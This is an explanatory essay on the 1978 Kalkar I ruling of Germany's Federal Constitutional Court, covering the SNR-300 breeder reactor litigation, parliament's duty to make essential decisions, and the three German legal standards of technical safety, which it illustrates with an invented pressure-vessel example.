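# The Kalkar I decision (1978) and Germany's three legal standards of technical safety

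## The reactor, the lawsuit and the question before the court

Kalkar I is the usual name for a decision that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave on 8 August 1978. The case concerned a new type of nuclear reactor, a fast breeder, under construction near the small town of Kalkar on the lower Rhine. Its licence rested on the Atomic Energy Act of 1959. The Act's licensing clause set no fixed safety values. It required applicants to take whatever precautions the "state of science and technology" made necessary, and officials, their experts and in the end the courts had to work out what that meant for a given plant. The court upheld the clause. It also compared the clause's wording with two less strict formulas in German technical law, the "generally recognised rules of technology" and the "state of the art". German law still uses all three.

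### The fast breeder

Ordinary nuclear power stations get most of their energy from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which rarely splits but can absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium, which is also a reactor fuel. A breeder reactor is designed to produce plutonium this way. It runs on fast neutrons, which water would slow down, so liquid sodium carries off the heat. *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978), the Chinese translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, describes the design of the Kalkar reactor, the SNR-300. A central zone of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide sits inside a blanket of uranium-238, where new plutonium forms. Two sodium circuits pass the heat on to water, and the steam drives a 300-megawatt turbine.

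*Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* (Marth 1992) is an insider's account. Marth ran the breeder project at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre from 1978 to 1989 and plainly regretted how it ended. When the centre took up the work in 1960, its managers expected breeders to replace existing types of power reactor. By the early 1970s the case for breeders had become more modest. Germany wanted a secure supply of cheap fuel, a working plant to show export customers, and something to offer in exchanges of know-how with other countries developing breeders. Belgium and the Netherlands shared the cost. The planners now thought breeder electricity would match the price of conventional nuclear power in the 1990s, but only if uranium became much more expensive.

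To save on fuel costs, the designers shrank the blanket after a review in autumn 1972, and the breeding ratio (fuel made for each unit of fuel used up) fell to just under 1. With its first core, the reactor would therefore have used slightly more fuel than it made, although it was called a breeder.

### From Düsseldorf to Karlsruhe

German authorities license a nuclear plant in stages. On 18 December 1972, two ministries of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial permit for Kalkar, which covered the site and the basic design. Josef Maas, a farmer who lived about a kilometre away, sued in February 1973 to annul it. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed the action on 30 October 1973, finding, according to Marth, that the permit infringed none of Maas's own rights. Maas appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster. Construction continued while the appeal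 was pending. On 18 August 1977, the Münster judges suspended the appeal and sent a question to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. A month later, some 35,000 opponents of nuclear power demonstrated at the site.

The referral followed a procedure in Article 100(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution. If the outcome of a case depends on a federal statute and the judge is convinced, not merely doubtful, that the statute is unconstitutional, the judge must suspend the case and ask the Federal Constitutional Court to rule on the statute. The judge may not simply refuse to apply it. The Constitutional Court's ruling applies to everyone, and the case then returns to the referring judge.

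The Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, so far as it allowed licences for fast breeders, was compatible with the Basic Law. It did not have to assess the reactor's safety. The referring court thought the provision breached the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, according to the abstract of its order, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978). If the Constitutional Court had agreed, the permit would have lost its legal basis however safe the reactor was. If it upheld the statute, Maas could still argue in the administrative courts that this particular plant failed the statutory test.

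The operating company, which had joined the lawsuit, told the judges that about 1.2 billion marks had already gone into the project and that stopping it would cost Germany up to 2 billion more.

On 8 August 1978 the Second Senate, one of the court's two panels, upheld the section; according to Marth, the decision was unanimous. In December the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to continue building the reactor. Maas, the farmer, kept suing. In April 1984 the Düsseldorf court heard experts on the worst imaginable accident and dismissed his actions against every permit up to 1982.

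### What section 7 requires of an applicant

Anyone who wants to build or run a plant that produces, processes or splits nuclear fuel needs a licence under section 7(1). The section does not mention breeders, or any other type of reactor. Under section 7(2) the authority may grant the licence only on six conditions:

1. Nothing casts doubt on the reliability of the applicant and the people in charge, and those in charge have the necessary expertise.
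2. The other staff know how to run the plant safely, what dangers may arise and which protective measures apply.
3. The applicant has taken "the precaution required by the state of science and technology" against damage from the construction and operation of the plant.
4. The applicant has made the necessary financial provision for legal liability.
5. The plant has the necessary protection against disruption and other interference by third parties.
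6. No overriding public interest, in particular clean water, air and soil, stands against the choice of site.

The authority has some discretion to refuse the licence even if an applicant meets all six conditions. The dispute was mainly about condition no. 3, which requires "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", as translated in the English excerpts of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

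The licensing of the SNR-300 shows how much can follow from so general a rule. The authority's reviewers insisted that the plant survive a Bethe–Tait accident, in which the core of a fast reactor collapses, the chain reaction runs away, and the fuel releases its energy explosively. The accident is named after two physicists who estimated its force in 1956. The tank and primary circuit had to withstand mechanical loads of up to 370 megajoules, and the builders had to install a cooled "core catcher" underneath for molten fuel in case the vessels failed. No parliament had voted on these two requirements, which Marth considers clearly stricter than international practice at the time and the main cause of the extra work that followed.

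### Four terms from constitutional law

The question of whether parliament should have voted on such things falls under what German lawyers call the *reservation of statute* (Gesetzesvorbehalt). Under this rule, the state may do certain things to people only if an act of parliament allows it. For example, a town hall may charge householders for clearing snow only if a statute permits the charge. In Kalkar I, the judges applied the rule to all executive acts that significantly affect the freedom and equality of citizens.

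On its own, that rule is easy to satisfy. Parliament could pass a school act with the single sentence "The ministry regulates the schools" and leave every decision to the ministry. The *essentialness doctrine* (Wesentlichkeitstheorie) prevents this by requiring parliament to make the essential decisions itself, above all those that bear on fundamental rights. Parliament would have to settle the grounds on which a school may expel a pupil, for example, but could leave the length of the lunch break to the ministry.

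Under the *requirement of definiteness* (Bestimmtheitsgebot), a statute must be worded precisely enough for people to understand their legal position and for courts to check what officials do. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour clearly meets this requirement, but a fine for "unpleasant behaviour in parks" would not. How much precision the constitution requires depends on the subject and on how deeply the rule affects people's lives.

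Statutes nevertheless contain many terms that cannot be applied mechanically. An *undefined legal term* (unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff) is one whose content agencies and courts work out case by case. One example is "reliability" in the first condition of section 7(2), which is also required for a pub licence. The licensing office considers evidence such as past convictions and unpaid taxes, and a court can review its conclusion. The "state of science and technology" is also an undefined legal term, but the stakes are far higher than in pub licensing.

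### The fear of a plutonium economy

The referring court was troubled by the "plutonium economy", an energy supply in which large amounts of plutonium circulate between reactors, storage sites, fuel factories and reprocessing plants, which recover it chemically from spent fuel. It probably would not have referred the statute to the Federal Constitutional Court over one prototype alone. In their submissions, as that court recorded them, the parties disagreed about almost every aspect of the plutonium economy.

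The referring court argued that a breeder's first load of plutonium has to come from conventional reactors, so a country that wants breeders must start stockpiling it. The plaintiff estimated the first load at Kalkar at about 850 kilograms of fissile plutonium and expected 120 breeders by 2025. The federal interior minister, speaking for the government, answered that breeders changed only the scale of an existing fuel cycle. By the minister's figures, the light-water reactors then running or under construction would produce some 3,600 kilograms of fissile plutonium a year in any case, and the whole fuel cycle of the SNR-300 would hold 3,000 to 4,000. The operating company added that a breeder yields no more plutonium in a year than a conventional reactor of the same output. Even if true, this didn't address the plaintiff's complaint, which was about the quantities in circulation rather than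 net production.

The plaintiff also raised the risk of theft during transport, calculating that 120 breeders would need about 300,000 kilograms of fresh fuel elements a year, all of which would have to be moved from factory to reactor, with countless chances to divert some. The plaintiff said that five kilograms of plutonium would make a bomb the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that the chemistry for separating it from the uranium was simple and well known. The government planned to put reprocessing, fuel manufacture and final storage close together, so that pure plutonium would never leave the site and only a mixture with uranium would travel. It argued that separating the plutonium took practical knowledge that was not in the literature, that plutonium from power reactors was of limited use for weapons, and that terrorists were in practice unable to build a bomb. It conceded that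 it could not entirely rule out an explosive made from such material.

The plaintiff also expected that guarding so much plutonium would change the country. Security services would vet the staff, then their relatives and acquaintances, and eventually restrict how they lived. The plaintiff feared an expert who would work unnoticed in a plant for years and then attack it. The government denied that safety required a "totalitarian police state" and pointed out that the existing security system worked without comparable intrusions.

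On waste, the referring court reasoned that a country that commits itself to reprocessing gives up the option of burying its spent fuel directly. It warned that if a political or economic crisis later made it impossible to reprocess the breeders' fuel, large amounts of plutonium-239, with a half-life of 24,390 years, would have to go into final storage after all, and every later generation would need to know where it lay. The minister replied that the country already had the problem of final storage, and that the open details would be settled by the time a repository was built.

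The plaintiff also went further than the referring court on accidents, estimating that a major release from the SNR-300 could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone.

Much of this disagreement stemmed from different views of what the authority was licensing. The government and the company described a single prototype that would provide experience for a later decision. The plaintiff saw the prototype as the first step in a course that nobody would abandon once the money had been spent. The Federal Constitutional Court took the government's view of the prototype and expected parliament to decide on industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest. It declined to take evidence on the feared consequences because they depended mainly on political developments that no witness could foresee. The courts therefore never resolved the factual dispute over bombs and stockpiles.

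### What became of the reactor

The builders completed the SNR-300 in May 1985, when they filled the tank and the primary circuits with sodium, but the reactor was never loaded with fuel. The operator had applied in 1983 for permission to load the fuel and in 1984 for permission to run the plant. The Social Democrats, who had turned against the project, won the state election in North Rhine-Westphalia in the same month that the reactor was completed. In mid-1986, shortly after the Chernobyl accident, the responsible state minister announced that the ministry could no longer give the favourable overall assessment on which every further permit depended. The federal environment minister issued binding instructions to the state in 1988. The state challenged them before the Federal Constitutional Court and lost in May 1990, but the permits still did not come. In March 1991 the federal research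 ministry, three electricity companies and the manufacturer Siemens agreed to stop funding the project, and the site later became an amusement park.

Marth blames the state government and quotes the head of the main technical inspection body, who wrote in 1986 that there were no safety reasons not to start the reactor. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, also attributes the missing operating licence to the state's turn against plutonium, but cites Marth's history for this. Winter attributes the wider failure of the German breeder programme to public protest and economics as well. The economics were certainly bad, and by 1988 even the president of the German Atomic Forum, who also headed a regional electricity company, disputed that the SNR-300 had any research value.

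The often-cited cost of 7 billion marks is about right if the builders used their whole budget. The 1972 contracts were based on a cost of 1.535 billion, but by 1983 the construction estimate had risen to 6.5 billion. An audit of the overrun up to mid-1982 traced nearly half of it to price increases during the delays. Keeping the finished plant on standby cost 84 million from mid-1986 to spring 1987 and about 105 million a year from 1988, which brings the total to roughly 6.9 billion. Electricity companies, the manufacturer and the Belgian and Dutch governments paid part of this. The German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Schneller Brüter/Kalkar* (1991), lists 3,357.2 million marks from the research ministry, including standby costs, and about 286 million in investment subsidies from the federal budget.

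## Whether parliament had to write the safety rules itself

All sides in the Kalkar case accepted that parliament had decided in 1959 to allow nuclear power. They disagreed about how much else it had to decide.

### The case against section 7

The referring court in Münster treated the essentialness doctrine as a matter of degree. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the referral, the Münster judges considered four things: how precarious the protection of fundamental rights is, how much the matter means to the public, how widely it divides political opinion, and how intensively the state acts. The higher a decision ranked on these points, the more concretely parliament had to settle it, and a fast breeder ranked high on all four.

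The referring court thought section 7 fell short by this measure. Parliament had approved nuclear power in principle, but the section's licensing conditions were so general that officials could approve a breeder without going back to parliament. Section 1 listed protecting life, health and property from nuclear hazards as one of the Act's purposes, and the court thought that achieving it would depend on officials alone.

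The judges conceded that the Act also regulated matters such as transport and waste, and that its controls appeared complete. But they thought the controls would come too late, because once a country has built up stocks of plutonium and committed itself to reprocessing, its agencies can only react to a development that parliament no longer controls. This was the best argument for the referral. If one decision narrows all the later ones, parliament has to make it at the start, because it may have few options left in twenty years.

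The state government, defending its permit, thought the argument illogical because the same words in section 7 applied to ordinary reactors and to breeders, and could not be precise enough for one type and too vague for the other. But if the required precision rises with the risk, the same wording can be enough for a moderate risk and too little for a grave one. The state government's stronger argument was that the referring court was really accusing parliament of haste. That was a political complaint, and more precise licensing conditions would not remove the feared dangers. The operating company, relying on an opinion by the law professor Fritz Ossenbühl, added that the referring court had never said what the missing rules should contain, so a parliament told to be "more concrete" would not have known when it had done enough.

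The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, suggested that the open wording of section 7, as it stood, allowed the authority to refuse a breeder reactor as well as permit one. If breeders brought dangers that nobody could control, the required precautions would not yet be possible, and the authority would have to refuse the licence.

### The Constitutional Court's answer

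The Constitutional Court began by rejecting the idea that every important decision belongs to parliament. The Basic Law gives some weighty political choices to others. The chancellor sets the general lines of policy, for example, and the government can break off diplomatic relations with another country. The Bundestag can elect a new chancellor or use its power over the budget, but it cannot take these decisions itself. Its members are the only federal politicians whom the people elect directly, yet the government has democratic legitimacy too, because the constitution itself establishes it as a branch of the state. Nor does political controversy move a decision from one branch to another, which disposed of one of the referring court's four factors. (The English excerpts of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment have the judges deriving a general priority of parliament from the principle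 of democracy. This is a translation error, and the decision's first headnote says the opposite.)

The referring court was right that permitting nuclear power required a statute. The case concerned legislation, which the Basic Law assigns to parliament. German lawyers had once required a statute mainly where the state interfered with a citizen's freedom or property. By the 1970s the Constitutional Court had moved beyond that test to the essentialness doctrine, under which parliament must make essential decisions itself. Permitting nuclear power was plainly such a decision, because it would affect people's freedom, equality and general living conditions and require extensive regulation. The rules for licensing individual plants were essential too, since a licence affects the neighbours as well as the operator.

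But the judges found that parliament had already made the decision and that it covered breeders. Section 2 of the Act lists plutonium-239 among the nuclear fuels, and the official reasons for section 7 mention reactors that split nuclear fuel or produce plutonium-239. Since plutonium is only a by-product in a light-water reactor, the judges took the mention of plutonium production to mean breeders above all. Experts already knew in 1959 how important breeders might become.

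This evidence shows that the drafters had breeders in mind, but not that members of parliament had thought through a plutonium economy. The court said they did not have to prove that they had. Parliament bears political responsibility for a statute's consequences whether or not the text lists them. Similarly, road traffic law is not unconstitutional because it does not declare that parliament accepts the risks of traffic.

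The court judged how precise the statute had to be by the depth of the intrusion and by the facts to be regulated. A statute can be less precise where those facts vary widely or are likely to change quickly. Both are true of technical safety. Even where a technology has stopped developing, a legislature can rarely list every requirement for every plant, and nuclear technology was still changing fast. Trade law had long used terms such as "reliability" without raising constitutional problems. The statute's terms would also become less vague over time as ordinances, official practice and court rulings clarified them.

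These criteria conflict, because the threat to life calls for more precision and the pace of change for less. Rainer Wolf, the most thorough of the critics, compared the result with the court's rulings on schools in his paper *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht Hüter der Umwelt* (1984). The court had required parliament itself to decide on a compulsory orientation stage, the reform of the upper school years and even sex education, but it accepted one general clause from 1959 for the dangers of nuclear energy. School structures change slowly, and a member of parliament can understand them without an engineering degree. That explains why parliament finds schools easier to regulate, but it does not make reactor safety any less essential.

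The court's main argument was that precise rules in this field would harm the rights they were supposed to protect. If the 1959 Act had specified the cooling capacity that engineers then thought sufficient, an operator who provided it in 1978 would have satisfied the law even if research had since shown it to be too low. The authority would have had to wait for an amendment before requiring more. Under the open wording, the requirement rises as soon as research shows that more is needed. The judges called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and said that rigid rules would be a step backwards at the expense of safety.

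The court had a second reason, which would hold even if parliament could amend its statutes quickly. The risk from a plant depends on the site, the strength of the materials, the methods of calculation, the paths by which radiation could reach people, and how the staff behave, and the importance of each depends on the others. A weakness in one component matters less if several independent safety systems back it up, so a figure that is right for one plant may be wrong for another. Someone therefore has to judge each plant as a whole, and the court thought the executive was better equipped to do this than parliament, since it can issue ordinances and decide individual cases.

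### When the facts change

An open clause lets safety requirements keep up with engineering, but it does not settle whether parliament's original decision to allow a technology still makes sense. On that question, the court held that the constitution may oblige parliament to review a law if new developments that parliament could not have foreseen cast decisive doubt on the law's basis. Parliament may still conclude that the law should stay as it is.

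The court found no breach in 1978. Everyone agreed that the feared consequences had not yet occurred, and the SNR-300 was only a prototype. Its core would hold about 900 kilograms of plutonium, and each year the operator would remove about a third of the fuel elements for reprocessing. Two large light-water reactors of the Biblis type discharged about as much plutonium every year. The Bundestag had also followed the subject through regular government reports and had approved about three billion marks for breeder development. Both government and opposition wanted to continue the research.

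Nobody could yet say whether breeder reactors would do more good than harm. The judges held that in such a situation the choice lies with parliament and the government, and that a court would have no legal standard for substituting its own assessment. They added that all state bodies must try to recognise dangers early. If signs appeared that the referring court's fears were likely to come true, parliament might have to legislate again, but the political branches would have primary responsibility for judging whether such signs existed.

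In a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues 1981), Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, singled out this passage on the limits of the courts as central to the German understanding of the separation of powers. The lecture also describes how the duty developed in January 1981, when the court ruled on a complaint by people living near Düsseldorf airport that the state had failed to protect them from aircraft noise. The court rejected the complaint but thought it possible that citizens could, in an extreme case, complain directly about parliament's failure to improve an outdated law. Benda pointed out that the conditions for such a complaint were strict.

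The duty to re-examine does not fully address the referring court's concern, because it applies only after the facts have changed, and the Münster judges feared that by then nobody would be able to turn back. The Constitutional Court's conclusion therefore depended on its view that one prototype left the later choice open. That view proved right, since Germany abandoned the reactor and built no others, though without the parliamentary decision the court had expected.

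### Fixed limits within an open law

The argument from safety shows that a statute consisting only of fixed values would be worse than section 7, but not that section 7 was good enough. To conclude that it was, the court relied on its earlier rulings, which permit undefined legal terms in principle, and on parliament's freedom to choose between an open term and a detailed rule. It also said that people must tolerate some vagueness, at least where parliament could otherwise pass only impractical rules or none at all.

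But parliament could have set upper limits for some dangers and left everything below those limits to the open clause. The judges said that parliament could undoubtedly fix values for factors that were stable enough, and gave ceilings for certain kinds of radiation exposure as an example. Such a ceiling would not have held back safety, because an operator who stayed under it would still have had to take every further precaution that science required.

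Germany already had rules of this kind, but the executive had issued them in an ordinance. The Radiation Protection Ordinance limited the dose from a nuclear plant in normal operation to 30 millirem (0.3 millisieverts) a year. It also required operators to keep exposure as low as possible, so the limit did not become a target. According to Benda, the Federal Administrative Court treated the dose values as limits that no plant could exceed.

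Some numerical limits were therefore workable, which left the question of who should set them. The Constitutional Court held that parliament was free to set limits but had no duty to do so. Its main reason, the need to adapt quickly, is convincing for accident scenarios and reactor components but less so for a basic ceiling on the public's exposure. A government can tighten an ordinance faster than parliament can amend a statute, but it can also relax one without a vote in the Bundestag.

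### Who makes up the "regulatory deficit"

The court acknowledged that when the legislature uses open terms, it passes the difficulty on to agencies and courts, which have to make up for what the judgment calls the "regulatory deficit". Legal scholars have argued about this ever since. Hwang (2011) observes in *Der „unbestimmte Rechtsbegriff“ als Rechtsbegriff* that they regularly cite the undefined legal term as the main evidence of the law's failure to steer technology.

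Wolf argued that the deficit extended beyond the agencies. Nuclear engineering needs many detailed rules, and by the early 1980s Germany had about 400 sets of them, of which only about a dozen were legal provisions. The rest included 51 decisions by a joint committee of the states, more than 100 standards from DIN, the private German standards institute, and many guidelines from the ministry's advisory commissions. The Nuclear Safety Standards Commission had planned more than 100 further rules. The state's provisions dealt mainly with procedure. Committees in which the reactor industry and the electricity companies had strong influence set the thresholds for how safe a plant had to be. The licensing authorities lacked the expertise to check the results themselves, so they turned to outside experts, many from the same circles. Wolf called this "private government", a term from American political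 science.

The judgment partly answers this objection by requiring the authority to take account of all tenable scientific knowledge and forbidding it to decide arbitrarily. Its decisions can also be challenged in court, although the judges did not settle how closely a court should check them. These safeguards address the transfer of power from parliament to the executive, but they do little about the further transfer from the executive to committees outside the state, which the judgment does not discuss.

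A more detailed statute, however, probably would not have solved that problem. To write the 400 rulebooks itself, parliament would have had to consult the same engineers, and it would probably have copied their figures. Wolf's proposal was more modest. If parliament could not settle the content of the rules, it should at least decide who sits on the committees that write them and what procedure they follow. That decision was also "essential", and it would have made up for some of what parliament left open. The court's argument about fast-changing technology does not count against this proposal, because the composition of a committee does not go out of date with every new reactor design.

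Two constitutional judges, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, came close to this position in their 1979 dissent in a case about the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear power station. They thought open legal terms were easier to accept if a formal procedure, which courts could check, ensured that the authority examined the essential factors. They therefore considered it constitutionally important who could take part in the licensing procedure and influence its outcome. Wolf welcomed this emphasis on procedure but doubted that it would solve the problem, because in environmental matters authorities and companies often settled things informally before the public had its say.

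### Statutes that name a private standard

Since private committees write so many of the rules, parliament might simply name a committee's standard in the statute. German lawyers distinguish several ways of doing this. *Technische Regelsetzung im Selbstverwaltungsbereich in Deutschland und Europa* (2010), an article in the trade magazine *energie | wasser-praxis*, compares them. The magazine is not a neutral source, because it belongs to the gas and water association DVGW, which writes such standards itself, but the article explains the techniques clearly.

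Parliament can copy the standard into the statute or refer to one particular edition by its date. Either way, legislators can read what they are making compulsory, and readers know exactly what the law requires. But parliament has to amend the statute when engineers learn something new, which is the drawback the Constitutional Court saw in rigid rules.

A *dynamic reference* avoids this. Suppose a statute requires boilers to comply with a certain DIN standard "as amended from time to time". When the committee publishes a new edition, boiler makers have a new legal duty, although no member of parliament has seen the text and no authority has approved it. Many German lawyers consider this a breach of democracy and the separation of powers, because parliament has handed part of its law-making power to a private body.

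An open term such as "state of science and technology" also changes in content without a vote, but unlike a dynamic reference, it lets officials and judges decide what the law requires. A private standard is then only evidence of that requirement. If the standard is out of date or the industry has made it too lenient, the authority can demand more, and a court can find a plant unlawful even if it fully meets the standard. Under a dynamic reference, the standard itself is the legal requirement, and officials and judges have to apply it even if they think it is wrong.

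Parliament may use some dynamic references, including references to rules made by another legislature. References to another legislature's rules face a particularly strict test because they can shift law-making power without anyone noticing. Criminal statutes must also be worded so that people can normally foresee whether they risk punishment. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed in 2016 that a criminal statute may describe an offence by referring to other provisions if it makes clear enough which ones it means.

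German statutes often take a middle course. Section 49 of the Energy Industry Act requires energy installations to follow the generally recognised rules of technology, and presumes that a gas installation does so if it complies with the DVGW's rules. An operator who follows those rules need not prove anything more, but one who uses another method must show that it is equally well recognised. Opponents can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that a rule is faulty or outdated. According to energie | wasser-praxis, the presumption must be rebuttable because otherwise parliament would again be delegating its power to make law.

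Even so, some constitutional lawyers think section 49 gives the association too much freedom. Some other laws add a public check. In workplace safety, for example, a committee with members from government, industry and science draws up the rules, and the presumption applies only once the labour ministry has published them. Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act names no association and contains no such presumption. An operator who has followed every published standard may still have to do more if the latest scientific knowledge requires it.

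## What each of the three standards demands

The Constitutional Court compared the three standards while considering whether section 7(2) no. 3 was precise enough. The judges explained that parliament can keep safety law up to date with engineering by referring to the generally recognised rules of technology, the state of the art, or the state of science and technology. They drew on a 1976 article by the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer about how the law takes up technical rules. Only the state of science and technology was in dispute. The judges gave the other two standards a few sentences each to show what parliament could have chosen instead.

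An invented example shows how different the results can be under the three standards. A company wants to run a chemical vessel in which the pressure can rise suddenly. Hundreds of plants use a relief valve that opens within two seconds. A single plant has used an electronic system that opens within half a second, and it has worked without trouble for three years. Researchers then discover that an impurity often found in the raw material can make the vessel burst within a hundredth of a second. Nobody can build a device that opens that fast. The statute in this example contains only one safety rule, which uses one of the three formulas.

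### Generally recognised rules of technology

The Federal Constitutional Court's example of a clause using the generally recognised rules of technology was section 3(1) of the Machinery Protection Act of 1968. It allowed manufacturers and importers to put machines and other work equipment on the market only if the design protected people in line with those rules. The court explained that officials and judges applying such a clause only have to find out what most practitioners in the field think, not decide whether the practitioners are right.

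In the example, the ordinary relief valve is enough. An official can see that hundreds of plants use it and that engineers trust it, and can grant the licence without studying the electronic system or the new research. The drawback is that the law always lags behind technology, because engineers have to hear of an improvement, try it and come to trust it before anyone has to install it.

The formula goes back at least to the Prussian General Code of 1794, whose chapter on crimes required builders to follow the recognised rules of building. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), another article from the gas and water association's magazine, describes this history. It defines a rule as generally recognised if the prevailing view among those concerned is that the rule serves the statute's purpose and has proved itself in practice, or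 soon will. The rule need not be written down. Those concerned include users, consumers and public authorities as well as engineers, a wider circle than the court's practitioners.

The Machinery Protection Act allowed manufacturers to depart from the recognised rules if they achieved the same safety by other means. So the company could choose the electronic system, but would have to show that it was at least as safe as the valve.

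### State of the art

For the state of the art, the court pointed to section 5 no. 2 of the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which deals with air pollution, noise and similar effects of industrial plants. The section required operators to take precautions against harmful effects, in particular by limiting emissions with state-of-the-art measures. The court said this formula moves the legal yardstick to the front line of technical development. A better method can therefore become compulsory before most of the industry has adopted it.

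The company can therefore no longer rely on everyone else's use of the ordinary valve. The authority has to find out whether the electronic system would work in the new plant. The system's maker will point to three years without trouble at one plant, and the valve manufacturers may answer that success at one well-run plant is little evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. Counting engineers' opinions will not settle the matter, since most of them have never worked with the system. Officials, and later perhaps judges, have to enter the engineers' dispute and work out which measures are technically necessary, suitable and appropriate.

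If they conclude that the electronic system would work, the company has to install it. They cannot require the hundredth-of-a-second device, because it is not part of any existing technology. Under this formula alone, the company would get its licence even though the vessel might burst. The real Immission Control Act avoids that result because section 5 no. 1 imposes a separate duty not to cause harmful effects or other dangers.

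### State of science and technology

Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act adds science to the formula. An applicant must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not engineers can currently build them. If they cannot, the authority must refuse the licence. Benda and colleagues quote this passage of the judgment and trace it to the Federal Administrative Court, which laid down the rule in a 1972 case about the Würgassen nuclear power station. That court had also held that protecting people took priority over the Act's other aim of promoting nuclear energy.

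The English excerpts of the judgment omit the refusal rule. They also obscure the meaning of the sentence before it, which in their version "requires the legislature to make even stronger efforts" to keep regulations up to date. In the German text, the legislature forces the legal requirements to keep pace with new knowledge by referring to science. A reader who has only the English version could easily mistake the nuclear standard for a stricter form of the state of the art.

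In the example, the authority must turn the company down, even though the electronic system is the best in the world and the company is willing to pay for anything on the market. The company can wait until somebody invents a faster device, or it can change the process. If it can remove the impurity before the raw material enters the vessel, the danger disappears and the faster device is no longer necessary.

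At Kalkar, the builders could meet the reviewers' costly demands for protection against a core collapse. If those precautions had been necessary but impossible, the authority would have had to refuse the permit.

The drawback of this formula is that officials and judges have to take a position on disputes among scientists. Another laboratory may repeat the experiment with the impurity and find no dangerous rise in pressure. Such a dispute can be harder to resolve than one about equipment such as a valve, which engineers can test. Nobody can test a reactor by letting a major accident happen, so the experts have to argue from models and data on smaller failures.

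Rudolf Lukes, a specialist in technology law, objected that the courts had ignored half of the statutory phrase. The Act refers to science *and* technology, but the courts read it as making science alone determine what was necessary, and they equated the state of science with the state of human knowledge. Benda conceded that this was awkward, because knowledge is never complete and someone can always think of a further safety demand, including one that is unaffordable or impossible to meet.

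The objection is right about what limits the requirement, but it goes too far if it means that technology no longer matters. Engineers still determine which precautions are available, and an applicant has to use the available ones that scientists consider necessary. The courts refused to accept the lack of a solution as an excuse for leaving a danger uncontrolled. Lukes's preferred reading of the phrase would limit the requirement to what is feasible, so an applicant could get a licence despite a danger that everyone recognised, simply because nobody had found a way to control it.

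The court limited the required precautions by what it called practical reason, rather than demanding absolute safety, and treated the remaining uncertainty as a residual risk that everyone has to bear. Even with this limit, the standard is "conceivably high", according to Raetzke's expert statement to the Bundestag about keeping nuclear power stations in operation.

| Standard | The court's example | What officials and judges must find out | Drawback | Result in the invented example |
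|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Machinery Protection Act 1968, section 3(1) | What most practitioners accept | The law lags behind technology | The ordinary valve is enough |
| State of the art | Federal Immission Control Act, section 5 no. 2 | What the most advanced workable technology can do | They are drawn into disputes among engineers | The company must install the electronic system if it would work in this plant |
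| State of science and technology | Atomic Energy Act, section 7(2) no. 3 | What the latest scientific knowledge holds necessary | They are drawn into disputes among scientists | The authority must refuse the licence |

### How three options became a "three-step theory"

The judges wrote that the Atomic Energy Act goes "a step further" than statutes based on the state of the art, and commentators developed this into a general scheme. In the 1981 lecture, Benda presented the three formulas in ascending order as the terms that set the limits of acceptable risk throughout technical safety law. By 2005, *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* credited the Constitutional Court with a "three-step theory" (Drei-Stufen-Theorie) that had largely prevailed.

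According to the same article, legal writers had counted about forty variants of these clauses in German law. Some statutes referred to the recognised rules of building, others to the recognised rules of safety technology or to "new, established scientific findings". The three-step scheme was useful to lawyers because they could at least ask which step an unfamiliar phrase was closest to.

The scheme also acquired content that did not come from the court. The article states that the choice of formula depends on how dangerous an activity is and how well people can control the danger. This is a sensible guide for drafting, but the court did not require parliament to follow it. The article also links each standard to a different kind of rule-maker. Private bodies such as DIN write most of the generally recognised rules, while official committees or the authorities mostly write the rules for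 the two stricter standards.

The article also adds costs to the court's comparison. It says that rule-makers take costs into account when writing generally recognised rules, give them less weight in some areas under the state of the art, and ignore them under the nuclear standard when averting a danger. It cites the Kalkar decision as an instruction to consider costs when drafting generally recognised rules, but the court's comparison contains no such instruction. On the nuclear standard, Benda found no direct indication in the judgment of whether costs may count at all. The association behind the article writes generally recognised rules, so it had an interest in a reading that lets its committees consider costs.

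The article's most serious change is to the definition of the state of science and technology, which it describes as the stage of development of the most advanced methods and installations that leading experts consider necessary. This wording suggests a scale from ordinary equipment to the newest. A device that nobody can build has not reached any stage of development, so the definition leaves no room for the refusal rule, under which a licence must be denied if the necessary precautions cannot yet be built. The generally recognised rules and the state of the art differ in how well established a method must be before the law requires it. Under the state of science and technology, which is the nuclear standard, the authority must first establish what is necessary and only then whether it exists.

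### Where the standards run together

The scheme is much neater than everyday practice, particularly in how it separates generally recognised rules from the state of the art. Section 3(6) of the Immission Control Act defines the state of the art as the stage of development of advanced processes, installations or methods of operation that makes a measure's practical suitability appear assured. Under the 1974 version, officials had to look above all at comparable methods that had already succeeded in operation. Parliament later broadened the definition to protect the environment as a whole and moved the criteria to an annex. They still include successful operation, but officials must also weigh the effort a measure takes against its benefits.

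This definition brings the state of the art closer to what practitioners already accept. A cautious official who wants assurance that a measure will work will look for plants that use it, and the more plants use it, the closer it comes to being generally recognised. The definition of generally recognised rules has also moved towards the state of the art, since it now includes methods that experts expect to be proven in practice soon. In the invented example, the electronic system could meet both definitions after a few more years of successful use.

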